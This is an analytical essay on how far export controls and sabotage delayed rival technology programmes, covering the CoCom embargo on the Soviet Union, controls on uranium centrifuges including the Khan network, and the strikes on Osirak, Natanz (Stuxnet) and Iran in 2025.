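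Smoother propellers make a submarine quieter, and so harder to track. Some accounts alleged that the sale of the Toshiba machines made Soviet submarines twenty times quieter and did between $1 billion and $100 billion worth of damage to the US Navy, a range too wide to tell us much. The Soviets had other help. Norwegian police found that Kongsberg had sold them 140 milling controllers through other countries between 1974 and 1984, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*. They were also using Western acoustic equipment to make submarines quieter. The Toshiba machines probably helped, but nobody has shown how many years they saved.

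Toshiba Machine had turned the Soviets down before, but Lind and Mastanduno write that it reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment in breach of the rules. The French government later defended that sale, saying that the machines were only "slightly above" the CoCom limits and that CoCom "did not work very well". The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reported that the Norwegian police also named firms in West Germany, Italy and Britain as suspects, but that most of the governments concerned ignored Norway's requests for help. A company that obeyed the embargo could thus lose business to one that didn't, with little sign that anyone would punish the offender.

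The sale came to light in the mid-1980s, by one account when an employee of the trading company reported it to CoCom. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million. A Japanese court convicted the company and two of its executives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company.

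This did not satisfy Congress. Members smashed a Toshiba radio for the cameras, and the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported proposals to keep all Toshiba products out of the United States for two to five years. The trade act that President Reagan signed in August 1988 was milder. For three years it banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company and stopped federal agencies from buying from the two parent companies. In 1976 the Bucy panel had proposed that any member country that leaked a technology should lose access to American know-how in that field, but Congress instead punished the firms, one of which belonged to an allied government.

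The pressure had some effect. Japan and Norway both strengthened their export controls and penalties after the affair, according to a US government paper released by the CIA.

### How far behind the Soviets were

Lind and Mastanduno cite three assessments of the embargo's effects. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export-control work, estimated that controls had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years in electronics. Philip Hanson, a specialist on the Soviet economy, concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. In 1982 the CIA reported that weak enforcement had allowed the Soviets to catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits.

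None of these assessments measures the delay. Mountain's figure of two to five years is a lag, so it only sets an upper limit on the delay. He had also served on the Bucy panel and was judging a policy that he helped to run. Hanson was more independent, but he gave no figure in years.

The Pentagon later estimated that the American lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The estimate relied on the Farewell documents, KGB papers that a Soviet source had passed to the West. If these figures are right, Soviet microelectronics advanced about as far in ten years as American microelectronics had in 16. They are hard to reconcile with Mountain's estimate that the lead was no more than five years in 1978, unless he was measuring something narrower. American officials disagreed by a factor of two or more on the size of the lag, and they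 also didn't agree on how much of it CoCom had caused.

We have better evidence on computers. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compared the dates when American and Soviet makers first delivered equivalent civilian products. The comparison was fairly easy because many of the Soviet products were copies.

| Technology | Soviet lag in late 1984 |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory chips | 3–5 years |
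| Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 years |
| Mainframe computers | 7–8 years |
| High-performance magnetic disks | about 10 years |

The main Soviet mainframes, the Ryad series, followed the design of IBM's System/360 and System/370. Copying saved the Soviets much of the cost of research and let them run IBM's software, but it also meant each new Soviet model arrived years after the American original. The Soviets had no supercomputer, whereas the first American one had gone on sale in 1976.

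The gap in scale was far larger. Companies outside the communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. The American firm DEC had installed almost 100,000 PDP-11 minicomputers by the end of 1981. The Soviets hoped to build about 1,000 minicomputers a year in their own main series, some of them copies of the PDP-11.

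The CIA thought that the Soviets had enough computers for their most important military projects, and that the shortages fell on civilian users and Eastern European allies. It rarely found that poor computers were delaying a particular weapon. The exceptions were systems that needed very fast machines, such as missile defence, where it thought the lag had probably delayed, weakened or prevented some projects. Because the military got priority for scarce goods, the embargo may have hurt Soviet factories more than the military it was meant to weaken.

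### Was the lag home-made?

The CIA listed many reasons for the lag in computers, but export controls were not among them. Factory managers were judged on production quotas and gained little by risking a new method. Because of secrecy, institutes often repeated each other's work. Design institutes sometimes designed machines that factories had to redesign before they could make them. Officials restricted access to computers because they worried that computers might loosen the state's control of information.

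Even when the Soviets got the technology, they could struggle to use it. They bought a turnkey computer memory factory for Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, from a Japanese firm, with enough documentation to build others like it. The firm handed it over in December 1976, the same year it stopped making that kind of memory itself. The plant could in theory make 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, under 5% of capacity, because Soviet base metals were of poor quality.

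The Soviets could buy Western chemical-plant equipment openly and imported a good deal of it, but Hanson found that these imports led to continued dependence rather than self-sufficiency. In one case, Soviet managers made a British supplier rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify which way to turn the valve, how many times, and that the operator should use both hands. Soviet industry would presumably have struggled with chipmaking equipment too, even if it had been free to buy it. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the Soviet economic system held the country back more than CoCom did.

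They are probably right about the economy as a whole, but their argument is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's microelectronics figures. The theft of chipmaking equipment could hardly have helped to halve the gap if the Soviets had been unable to absorb what they took. In 1985 the Office of the Secretary of Defense concluded that the Soviets could assimilate Western technology far better than it had previously believed. The Pentagon had a motive to exaggerate the threat. But military industries had the best engineers and first claim on materials, so both accounts may be true of different parts of the economy.

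The embargo could also make Western technology harder to absorb, because it restricted the long contact between supplier and buyer that the Bucy panel considered the best way to pass on technology. The CIA estimated that a Soviet team needed one to four years to learn how to copy an American microprocessor. It also thought that a turnkey plant or detailed production know-how would let the Soviets narrow a particular gap, "at least temporarily". This implies that withholding such help kept some gaps wider than they would have been.

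CoCom may have delayed the Soviets' use of the best computers by several years, because with free trade they could have bought IBM mainframes soon after release, limited mainly by their supply of hard currency. It probably did much less to delay their ability to build such machines, which depended on the factories and incentives that the CIA described. The embargo might even have encouraged domestic production, as Napoleon's blockade encouraged French spinning. Our guess is a delay of one to three years for military electronics and less for civilian industry, but somewhat higher or lower figures would also fit the evidence.

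### The quarrels, and the case for a partial delay

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from this history: control lists tend to grow, goods get through anyway, and enforcement causes quarrels among allies. The Toshiba affair was one such quarrel, but the worst was an earlier one over a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, the Reagan administration imposed sanctions on the Soviet Union and applied them to European firms working on the pipeline. Margaret Thatcher, usually a close ally of Reagan, said that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". European governments told their firms to carry out their contracts despite the American sanctions.

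The allies had agreed to keep military technology from the Soviets, but they hadn't agreed to use trade to punish Soviet foreign policy. They also had more to lose than the United States, because Western Europe traded more with the Soviet bloc. Yet conditions for an embargo were unusually good, because the members had the same military enemy and trade with the Warsaw Pact was at most 10% of their total trade. Lind and Mastanduno therefore expect controls on a major trading partner such as China to cause more trouble.

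American firms also lost sales to European and Japanese competitors when Washington enforced the rules more strictly than its allies did. Washington claimed authority over foreign goods containing American parts, which gave foreign manufacturers a reason to avoid those parts. Lind and Mastanduno blame such restrictions for a fall in American firms' share of the world satellite market from 63% to 41% between 1998 and 2005, after CoCom had ended.

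Defenders of the embargo thought it was worth these costs. The Soviet bloc had more troops and weapons in Europe, so NATO relied on having better weapons. Lichenstein (1987), in *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest*, argued that controls helped preserve this advantage. The Heritage Foundation's *A Need for Tighter Controls on High Tech Exports* argued that lost exports were small compared with what the West would have to spend on defence if the Soviets caught up. As long as Western firms kept improving their products, even a two-year delay meant that Soviet engineers were copying chips that the West was already replacing.

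Lind and Mastanduno accept part of this. They call CoCom a clear failure if its aim was to stop the Soviet Union from remaining a military rival, since it remained one for four decades. But they think it plausible that well-coordinated controls helped the West keep its technological lead. The main disagreement is about whether a small contribution to that lead justified the lost trade and the quarrels. A National Academies panel tried to keep the benefit with less harm by recommending a stronger CoCom with fewer restrictions on trade among its members. It also wanted Washington to give more weight to the economic health and unity of the alliance. The Bucy panel had wanted something similar, and both ran into the same difficulty, because each item on a list had a defender and few officials wanted to be blamed for removing one.

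The members dissolved CoCom in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996 and now has 42 participating states, including Russia. They keep a common list of arms and dual-use goods and exchange information about exports, but the arrangement targets no particular country and each government decides for itself what to sell. Russia has used its membership to obstruct updates to the list. The United States has therefore relied mostly on its own rules and separate deals with a few supplier countries to pursue its "small yard, high fence" policy, which aims to keep a narrow range of advanced technology from China.

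## Controls on uranium centrifuges

The Soviet Union was CoCom's target, but it cooperated with the United States on nuclear weapons because neither wanted more states, even its own allies, to have them. *Strategic Trade Controls and Emerging Tech* (2023), a University of Maryland report, concludes that this cooperation was more stable and successful than the embargo on conventional technology. The hardest test of this cooperation was the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium.

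### Why the centrifuge alarmed Washington

*The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) explains that the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon is producing the fissile material. A state can make plutonium in a reactor or enrich uranium. More than 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, but a bomb needs the slightly lighter uranium-235. The two are chemically identical, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by weight.

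During the Second World War the United States built a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to enrich uranium by gaseous diffusion. The plant employed about 12,000 people at its peak, had 44 acres under one roof and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014), quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), compares it with a small centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build such a plant. It would fit in a school cafeteria, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

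A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope moves towards the wall. Each machine separates very little, so a plant links many together. The Manhattan Project gave up on centrifuges partly because its trial machines kept breaking down. After the war Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner in the Soviet Union, helped to develop a smaller and more reliable machine. He left in 1956, and American officials persuaded him to repeat the work in an unclassified project at the University of Virginia.

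In 1954 Brazil tried to buy three centrifuges from a West German firm, and the State Department had the occupation authorities block the sale, although the machines would have needed many years to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. Burr (2015) describes the episode in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, using declassified records. Greater alarm came in February 1960, when Union Carbide, the company that managed Oak Ridge, estimated how soon other countries could make bomb material with centrifuges. Its estimates were about 5 years for advanced countries such as West Germany and Sweden, about 6.5 for Israel and Brazil, and about 8 for Cuba and Egypt if an advanced country helped them. As far as the company knew, nobody had yet run even two centrifuges linked together, but it expected engineers to solve that problem.

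John McCone, who headed the US Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that governments could keep centrifuge technology secret but thought it was "worth trying". In 1960 and 1961 the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to classify their centrifuge research. British experts pointed out that enough information was already public for someone to build an inefficient centrifuge, which could still make bomb material. The negotiations also leaked, and a front-page story in the New York Times made the centrifuge better known around the world. The United States did restrict access tightly at home. In late 1966 only 495 Americans had clearance for centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion.

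### Inspections and export rules

International inspections and common export rules followed. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency uses seals, cameras and detectors to check that nobody diverts civilian material to weapons, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy. In 1974, India exploded a nuclear device made with Canadian and American technology, and the United States invited six other exporters, including the Soviet Union, to agree on common rules. These seven countries became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The rules that members published in 1978 required inspections of exported nuclear goods and restraint in selling enrichment technology, according to *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025). By 2013,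 when the IAEA circulated an updated version, the group had 48 member governments.

Inspectors have a good record with ordinary power reactors. Mark Hibbs notes in *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation* (Squassoni, 2021) that the IAEA had never concluded that a state diverted plutonium from an inspected power reactor to make a bomb. Centrifuge plants are harder to police. Inspections are supposed to reveal cheating early enough for other governments to respond, but a civilian centrifuge plant can quickly switch to making bomb material. A secret plant is hard to find because it uses little electricity and looks like any other factory. Wood and colleagues also point out that a state with reactors has a legitimate reason to want centrifuges, and that a plant big enough to fuel one commercial reactor could make material for dozens of bombs a year.

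### Kemp's argument against relying on supply controls

Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had advised the State Department, thinks that technical difficulty once held back the spread of nuclear weapons but no longer does. The basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s and has not become harder to build, while machine tools, engineering education and access to information have improved almost everywhere. Ordinary developing countries were therefore bound to become able to build it eventually, and Kemp argues that this happened in the 1970s and 1980s.

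His evidence is the history of 21 centrifuge programmes in 20 countries. He interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran, and drew on once-secret American and British government studies. According to Nextgov's *Expert*, a news report on the study, he found that 14 countries had succeeded "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", which many or most developing countries could now match. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the 20 states had no outside help. Countries that developed their own simple centrifuge took two years on average.

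In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp named one remaining obstacle, knowing how to run a research programme. Libya failed at this, and Iraq possibly did too. Export controls can further hinder a badly run programme by forcing it to solve problems that a better supplier would have solved for it. Kemp would keep controls on high-performance centrifuges and on other routes to the bomb, but he thinks governments should stop expecting to "control the destiny of nations by regulating access to technology" and work on the reasons states want nuclear weapons.

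Some states want nuclear weapons because they feel threatened, and Kemp proposes reducing the threat. Others want the status, which he considers a harder problem. He suggests making nuclear weapons shameful, as chemical and biological weapons already are, though he admits this would take time and would require the United States to reexamine its own arsenal. Most of the countries with centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, never built nuclear weapons. Kemp thinks they were content to know that they could, and valued their ties with the United States and other countries more than a bomb.

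Kemp's study is strong evidence that controls cannot prevent the spread of centrifuges, but weaker evidence on whether they can delay it. Two years is the time needed to develop a working centrifuge. A state that wants a bomb must also build and run a plant full of them, obtain the uranium and make the weapon. Many of the successful countries had no plans for a bomb, so no foreign government was trying very hard to stop them. Jenkins reports that Kemp accepts controls as a hurdle, since they force a state to develop the centrifuge on its own and spend time finding out why it fails.

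Kemp's average suggests that a competent team can develop a simple centrifuge in two years without imports. Denying such a team a foreign design would then delay this step by roughly two years at most, because even a team with a design needs time to learn it. The delay could be much longer for a less competent team, so it depends on how competent the teams are in the governments that want the bomb.

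### What went wrong with the stolen plans

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery interprets some of the same history differently in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*. He divides the spread of a technology into four stages and calls only the first "diffusion", a narrower use of the word than usual.

| Stage | What happens | What can get in the way |
|---|---|---|
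| Diffusion | New users gain access to the technology | Export controls, better monitoring, sabotage |
| Adoption | They put it into production or wide use | Missing tacit knowledge, complexity, low absorptive capacity |
| Integration | They change their existing systems to make use of it | Poor management, dependence on foreign parts, weak motives |
| Stabilisation | Other states try to contain or reverse the spread | (This stage is itself the obstacle: norms, arms control, confidence-building) |

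Export controls mostly act on the first stage, so a government that looks only at leaks may overestimate how much they help the recipient. States transferred sensitive nuclear technology at least 14 times between 1958 and 2002, according to a count by the political scientist Matthew Kroenig that Montgomery cites, and the recipients often gained little from it.

Montgomery tests the idea on what should have been the easiest case for diffusion. Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands for Urenco, a British, German and Dutch enrichment company. After India's 1974 nuclear test, he copied centrifuge blueprints and took them home. Pakistan used enriched uranium in its first bomb, and Khan later sold parts and plans abroad. The usual account is that his theft and sales greatly accelerated the spread of nuclear weapons.

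The theft of centrifuge blueprints may have slowed Pakistan down, although it is widely regarded as the great failure of centrifuge secrecy. The blueprints were for a machine that Urenco had already abandoned. They were incomplete and partly wrong, and they did not explain the choice of materials or dimensions. Pakistan dropped its plans for a simpler centrifuge in favour of the stolen design, so it also had to redo its plans for the rest of the enrichment work. It could not make many of the parts and had to buy them through a network of foreign firms, which intelligence agencies could watch. By Kemp's figures, the Pakistani design took six years to complete, while simpler centrifuges developed domestically took two years on average.

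The detour probably delayed Pakistan by less than the full four years. The countries behind the two-year average include Sweden and Italy, which had far more industry to draw on, and Montgomery notes that the states that seek foreign help are often the ones least able to use it. Pakistan might have needed three or four years for the simple machine, in which case the detour delayed it by two or three. Export controls deserve little credit for this delay. Stewart found that Britain knew by 1976 that Pakistan was buying dual-use goods that no rule covered. But France would not agree to sell only to countries that opened all their nuclear sites to inspectors, and the suppliers stopped meeting in 1978 rather than work on other problems. For several years, Britain and the others had to arrange controls on particular goods case by case. The suppliers didn't meet again until 1991, after the discovery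 of Iraq's secret programme, and only then agreed on general rules for dual-use goods.

Khan's customers did worse than Pakistan. Iran received its first blueprints and parts in 1987 but didn't test its first complete set of 164 linked centrifuges until April 2006, 19 years later. The delay was partly due to a suspension of the programme that Iran agreed to in 2003, and partly to used and broken parts for a weak machine. Libya never got a working plant. Khan later said that the Iranians and Libyans lacked "the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". That was true, but the goods he sold them probably added to their difficulties. Iraq turned him down because it suspected a sting. Its own programme floundered until some disgruntled German engineers joined and helped it test a modified Urenco design just before the Gulf War in January 1991. The engineers seem to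 have been more useful than the drawings, like the British mechanics whom French mill owners hired.

Khan's customers all used machines with the same parts, so once American and British intelligence knew what Pakistan was ordering, they knew what to look for elsewhere. By 2000 they had learned that Khan was supplying Libya, and in 2003 they tracked a shipment from the factory to a German-owned ship, the BBC China, and had the ship intercepted. Libya then gave up its programme, and most of the equipment went to the United States. Knowledge of the shared design also helped the people who later sabotaged Iran's centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer virus.

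Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges was, on balance, a success for nonproliferation. That seems too strong. Pakistan got its bomb, and nobody knows how Iran or Libya would have done without Khan. He slowed them down if they would otherwise have built simple centrifuges themselves, but brought them closer to a bomb if they would otherwise have failed. Montgomery's argument also depends on governments making the mistake of trying to buy a shortcut. A state that read Kemp's study carefully would build the simple machine at home, with no supplier to betray it and fewer foreign orders for an intelligence agency to trace.

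### North Korea, where the technology did spread

North Korea came closer to this than Khan's other customers. It chose the better of the two Pakistani designs and moved quickly to make the parts itself, probably by 2009. It had earlier ordered aluminium tubes whose dimensions revealed their purpose. Montgomery thinks governments could have constrained the programme if they had handled this warning better.

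Yet the device North Korea first tested, in 2006, used plutonium, so the centrifuges did not bring forward its first bomb. They gave it a second source of bomb material and so a larger stockpile. Controlling centrifuges could not have kept North Korea from becoming a nuclear state, but it mattered a good deal for how many weapons the country would have, and the controls failed. Montgomery's framework fits the case well enough. North Korea had a strong motive, a good choice of design and its own workshops, and it got through adoption and integration. By then, export controls could block little that it still needed.

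### Why there are nine nuclear states

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there could be 15 to 25 nuclear powers within about a decade. There are nine today. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France already had nuclear weapons when he spoke, and China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have acquired them since. South Africa also built half a dozen weapons and then dismantled them.

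The comparison makes nonproliferation policy look somewhat better than it should, because Kennedy was giving a warning rather than a best estimate. Squassoni's collection also cites a Pentagon memo from earlier that year, which predicted eight more nuclear states, for a total of 12. Six more states have since acquired nuclear weapons, counting South Africa, though over a much longer period than officials had in mind. The memo listed cost, lack of military need, legal restrictions, foreign reactions, moral pressure and the hope that others would hold back as reasons why states might not build a bomb. Most of these are reasons not to want one, and the list doesn't include being unable to buy the equipment.

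A crude tally supports the same conclusion. Montgomery lists five countries that explored nuclear weapons and went no further (Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany) and two that pursued them only to a limited extent (Brazil and Argentina). He thinks the lack of a clear motive was a major reason they held back. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan could have kept Soviet weapons when the Soviet Union broke up but did not. Adding these ten countries and South Africa to today's nine nuclear-armed states gives 20, in the middle of Kennedy's range. Some of the ten might have failed if they had tried. But several were among the most capable industrial countries in the world, and it is hard to believe that export controls stopped West Germany or Japan.

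Alliances probably did more. *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, argues that America's European allies are unlikely to seek their own nuclear weapons because the United States protects them with its own. The NPT, which now has 191 parties, helped too. Knox and Squassoni write in the introduction to Squassoni's collection that most observers give it the pivotal role in halting the spread. Jenkins suggests that its members see a shared benefit in avoiding arms races with their neighbours. According to *Supply to Deny*, offers of civilian nuclear technology also drew states into the treaty and gave them more to lose by leaving. Suppliers gained this influence by selling technology, which is nearly the opposite of a supply control. Nicholas Miller argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that although a civilian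 programme gives a state more technical capacity, its political effects make a weapon less likely.

The case for supply controls rests on a different group of countries. At a Carnegie Endowment event (2010), Kroenig and the nuclear analyst David Albright discussed why states that pursue nuclear weapons rarely manage it alone. The Stockholm peace institute SIPRI's *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls* finds that foreign technology bought for peaceful purposes played a prominent part in the known cases of proliferation, and calls all of them failures of export control. This is compatible with Kemp's finding that most countries with centrifuges had developed them without help, because the two claims are about different countries. Sweden and Italy could build centrifuges alone but did not want the bomb enough to make one, while Libya and Iraq wanted one, or at least a programme, but could not get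 far alone.

If this pattern is general, supply controls are more useful than Kemp's average suggests, because they mostly affect the weaker teams. Those teams have to find middlemen, accept poor parts and wait, and each foreign order is another chance for their plans to leak. The political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch's 2019 article on the secondary effects of supply controls is aptly titled *Frustration and Delay*. The pattern may not last, though. Kemp argues that the fixed design gets easier for everyone to build, so each decade there are fewer governments that want a bomb and can't build a centrifuge.

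Supply and motive are also harder to separate than they appear in the debate over which matters more. A government with a mild interest in nuclear weapons may pursue them if it can buy an enrichment plant, but drop the idea if it would need 15 years and a smuggling network. In the historical record this would look like a lack of interest, even though the controls helped cause it. The policies also overlapped in time. One reviewer in an ISSF roundtable on Miller's book about American nonproliferation policy observed that the United States was threatening sanctions in the 1970s just as the suppliers were tightening their rules, which makes the effects difficult to tell apart.

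The controls also did harm, of which lost sales were a small part. Wood and colleagues argue that the effort to deny centrifuges to other countries helped turn the machine into a symbol of power. The governments of Pakistan and Iran both used it to win support at home, where giving in to foreign pressure would have looked like humiliation. Many states that oppose nuclear weapons also resent a system in which the original nuclear powers keep their arsenals and ask everyone else to give up more rights. Petrovics warns in *The Right Tool* (2021) that judging such policies only as successes or failures overlooks the dangerous reactions they can provoke.

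Our guess is that lack of desire, alliances and the NPT account for most of the gap between the number of nuclear states Kennedy warned of and today's nine, and that export controls on their own account for perhaps two or three countries at most. Even in those cases, the controls only delayed the programmes until something else ended them. Libya gave up its programme after the interception of the BBC China and a negotiation with Britain and the United States, and Iraq lost its programme after a war. The secrecy agreement of 1960 may have provided a similar delay on a larger scale. It held for about 15 years, until Khan's theft, and in that time governments negotiated the NPT and brought it into force. Nobody can show that the treaty would have failed if a dozen countries had been running centrifuges by 1968, but those countries would surely have been harder to persuade to sign.

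## Sabotage and air strikes against nuclear programmes

Export controls keep a nuclear programme short of parts and materials. Some governments have gone further and destroyed equipment a programme already had. In principle this is the most precise intervention, since the attacker can choose the one plant the programme cannot do without. In 1942–43 Norwegian saboteurs with Allied support attacked a plant at Vemork because it was German scientists' only source of heavy water, which they needed for reactor experiments.

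Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, a computer virus apparently damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2009, and Israel and the United States began bombing Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025. The effect of each attack depends both on how long it sets the programme back and on whether the target decides to rebuild and how hard it tries.

### Israel's strike on Osirak

In the mid-1970s Iraq tried to buy a French reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused and instead sold Iraq a research reactor, usually called Osirak, that was much less suited to making plutonium. The political scientist Dan Reiter recounts in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) that Israeli agents damaged the reactor's core at a French factory in April 1979. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor, which had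 never run, in a raid that took less than two minutes.

Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later estimated that the strike on the Osirak reactor had delayed Iraq's programme by as much as 15 years. Checking this requires an estimate of when Osirak would have given Iraq a bomb, which depends on how much plutonium it could produce. The CIA thought the reactor could make about 1 kg a year, Iraqi scientists thought 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. Even the most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5 kg, so producing enough for a first bomb would have taken anywhere from under a year to five years, assuming the work went undetected.

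Somebody probably would have noticed if Iraq had diverted plutonium from the Osirak reactor, because French technicians worked at the site all the time. According to Reiter, diverting enough for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used more fuel than research required. Iraq depended on France for that fuel, so France could have stopped the effort by sending no more.

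The strike also has serious defenders. Jeremy Tamsett, whom Reiter considers the ablest of them, argued that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which it still hadn't mastered when the Gulf War began in January 1991. Kenneth Pollack, a former National Security Council official, thought that even a modest setback was enough, because the inspections and sanctions after the war kept Saddam Hussein from ever getting a bomb. Reiter replies that Tamsett put the reactor's output at 25 kg of plutonium a year, three times the Israeli estimate. He adds that in 1991 Iraqi scientists still had several weapon design problems to solve, and would have faced the same problems with a plutonium bomb.

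Iraq responded to the strike by expanding its nuclear programme. Saddam released Jafar Dhia Jafar, the country's leading nuclear physicist, who had been in prison since 1979, and eventually put him in charge of the programme. It grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the NPT so that inspectors could confirm the reactor's destruction, while it kept the new programme hidden from them.

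Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the strike prompted Iraq to start a secret weapons programme but also forced it onto a harder and slower technical route. Despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a weapons capability ten years later. In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she adds that Iraq had wanted the reactor mainly so that its scientists could learn how to use a better one, if the country ever acquired one that nobody inspected.

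Some dispute that the weapons programme began only after the strike. Reiter cites a memoir by Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear physicist, in which Saddam orders his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979. But several people who knew the programme have accused Hamza of exaggerating his role in it, or worse. Jeffrey Lewis (2005), an arms control researcher, notes that the Iraqi scientists all dated the secret enrichment effort to the days just after the strike. Lewis would have preferred a reactor under inspection to a hidden enrichment plant.

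Jafar estimated in 1990 that the centrifuges would be ready by 1993 or 1994, when Iraq would have enough enriched uranium for one bomb. The strike therefore delayed Iraq only if Osirak would have led to a bomb sooner than that, with French technicians in the building. This could have happened if a French government had ignored the bomb work, but France had already refused Iraq the better reactor and was trying to switch Osirak to a fuel less useful for bombs. The delay was probably a few years at most, and the strike may have brought an Iraqi bomb closer. Iraq didn't get one because Saddam invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed, which Israeli planners could hardly have expected in 1981.

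### Stuxnet and the Natanz plant

Inspectors recorded Iran's case in much more detail. Its main enrichment plant, at Natanz, used copies of a Pakistani centrifuge that Khan's network had supplied. The Stuxnet virus, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, was apparently aimed at these machines.

Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, worked from the IAEA's quarterly reports. Iran had installed 8,692 centrifuges at the plant by November 2009, and it removed and replaced about 1,000 of them over the next few months. Up to 10% of the machines could fail in an ordinary year, but these failures came close together and mostly in one section of the plant. Albright and his colleagues thought Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation, though they could not rule out faulty parts.

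Yet the plant's output rose while the centrifuges were failing. Jones (2011), in *What Cyber Attack?*, calculated that by early 2011 Natanz was making about 90 kg of low-enriched uranium a month, 60% more than in 2009.

Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme range from years to nothing. Kaspersky Lab, a computer security company, suggested that it might have set back Iran's progress towards a bomb by five years or more. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, called the evidence of its impact circumstantial and concluded that the attack may have benefited Iran overall. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, she thought the attack had taught Iran to protect its facilities better and had persuaded the rest of the world that Iran had suffered a major setback, which let the programme progress quietly.

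A five-year delay is hard to believe, because Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013, according to the Cato Institute. But Barzashka's evidence doesn't rule out a shorter delay, and she concedes that growth might have been faster without the attack. The number of installed centrifuges is better evidence of a delay than the plant's output. It rose steadily until November 2009, but Jones puts it at only about 8,000 in February 2011, so the plant had not expanded in 15 months. In an analysis that month, quoted in Dawn, Albright and his colleagues concluded that the attack had delayed the plant's expansion but not the build-up of enriched uranium.

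Stuxnet was only partly responsible for that stall. *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks* (2011), from the United States Institute of Peace, reports that Iran was having trouble obtaining material for new centrifuges and may also have had problems making and assembling them. The inspectors' figures are consistent with a delay of several months to a year in the plant's growth, but the effect on how soon Iran could have made a bomb would have been much smaller.

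*The troubling Stuxnet effect*, a 2015 opinion article in The Christian Science Monitor, argued that the virus had delayed enrichment long enough for diplomats to negotiate that year's nuclear deal. The figures give this little support, because the programme Iran agreed to freeze in November 2013 was far larger than the one the virus had struck. The belief in a delay could still have mattered, because if Israeli leaders thought Iran had lost years, they would have had less reason to bomb it in 2010 or 2011. Nobody has shown that this happened, but if it did, the complacency Barzashka complained of also gave diplomats more time to negotiate.

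### The strikes on Iran since June 2025

The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's enrichment until the United States withdrew in 2018, after which Iran gradually broke the limits and began enriching uranium to 60%. Bomb material is usually enriched to about 90%. On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign, which the United States joined. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating.

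Officials disagreed within days about what the strikes on Iran had achieved. A leaked preliminary assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put the setback at a few months. The director of the CIA said Iran would need years to rebuild several key sites. Israel's Atomic Energy Commission put the setback at many years, and in early July the Pentagon's spokesman put it at one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could have some centrifuges enriching uranium again within months.

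Politics explains some of the disagreement, since governments like to report that their bombs worked. The damage was also hard to judge from outside, because much of the equipment was underground. But the officials were often estimating different things. Grossi was talking about a few groups of centrifuges, which could take Iran only months, while the CIA director was talking about replacing whole plants, which could take years.

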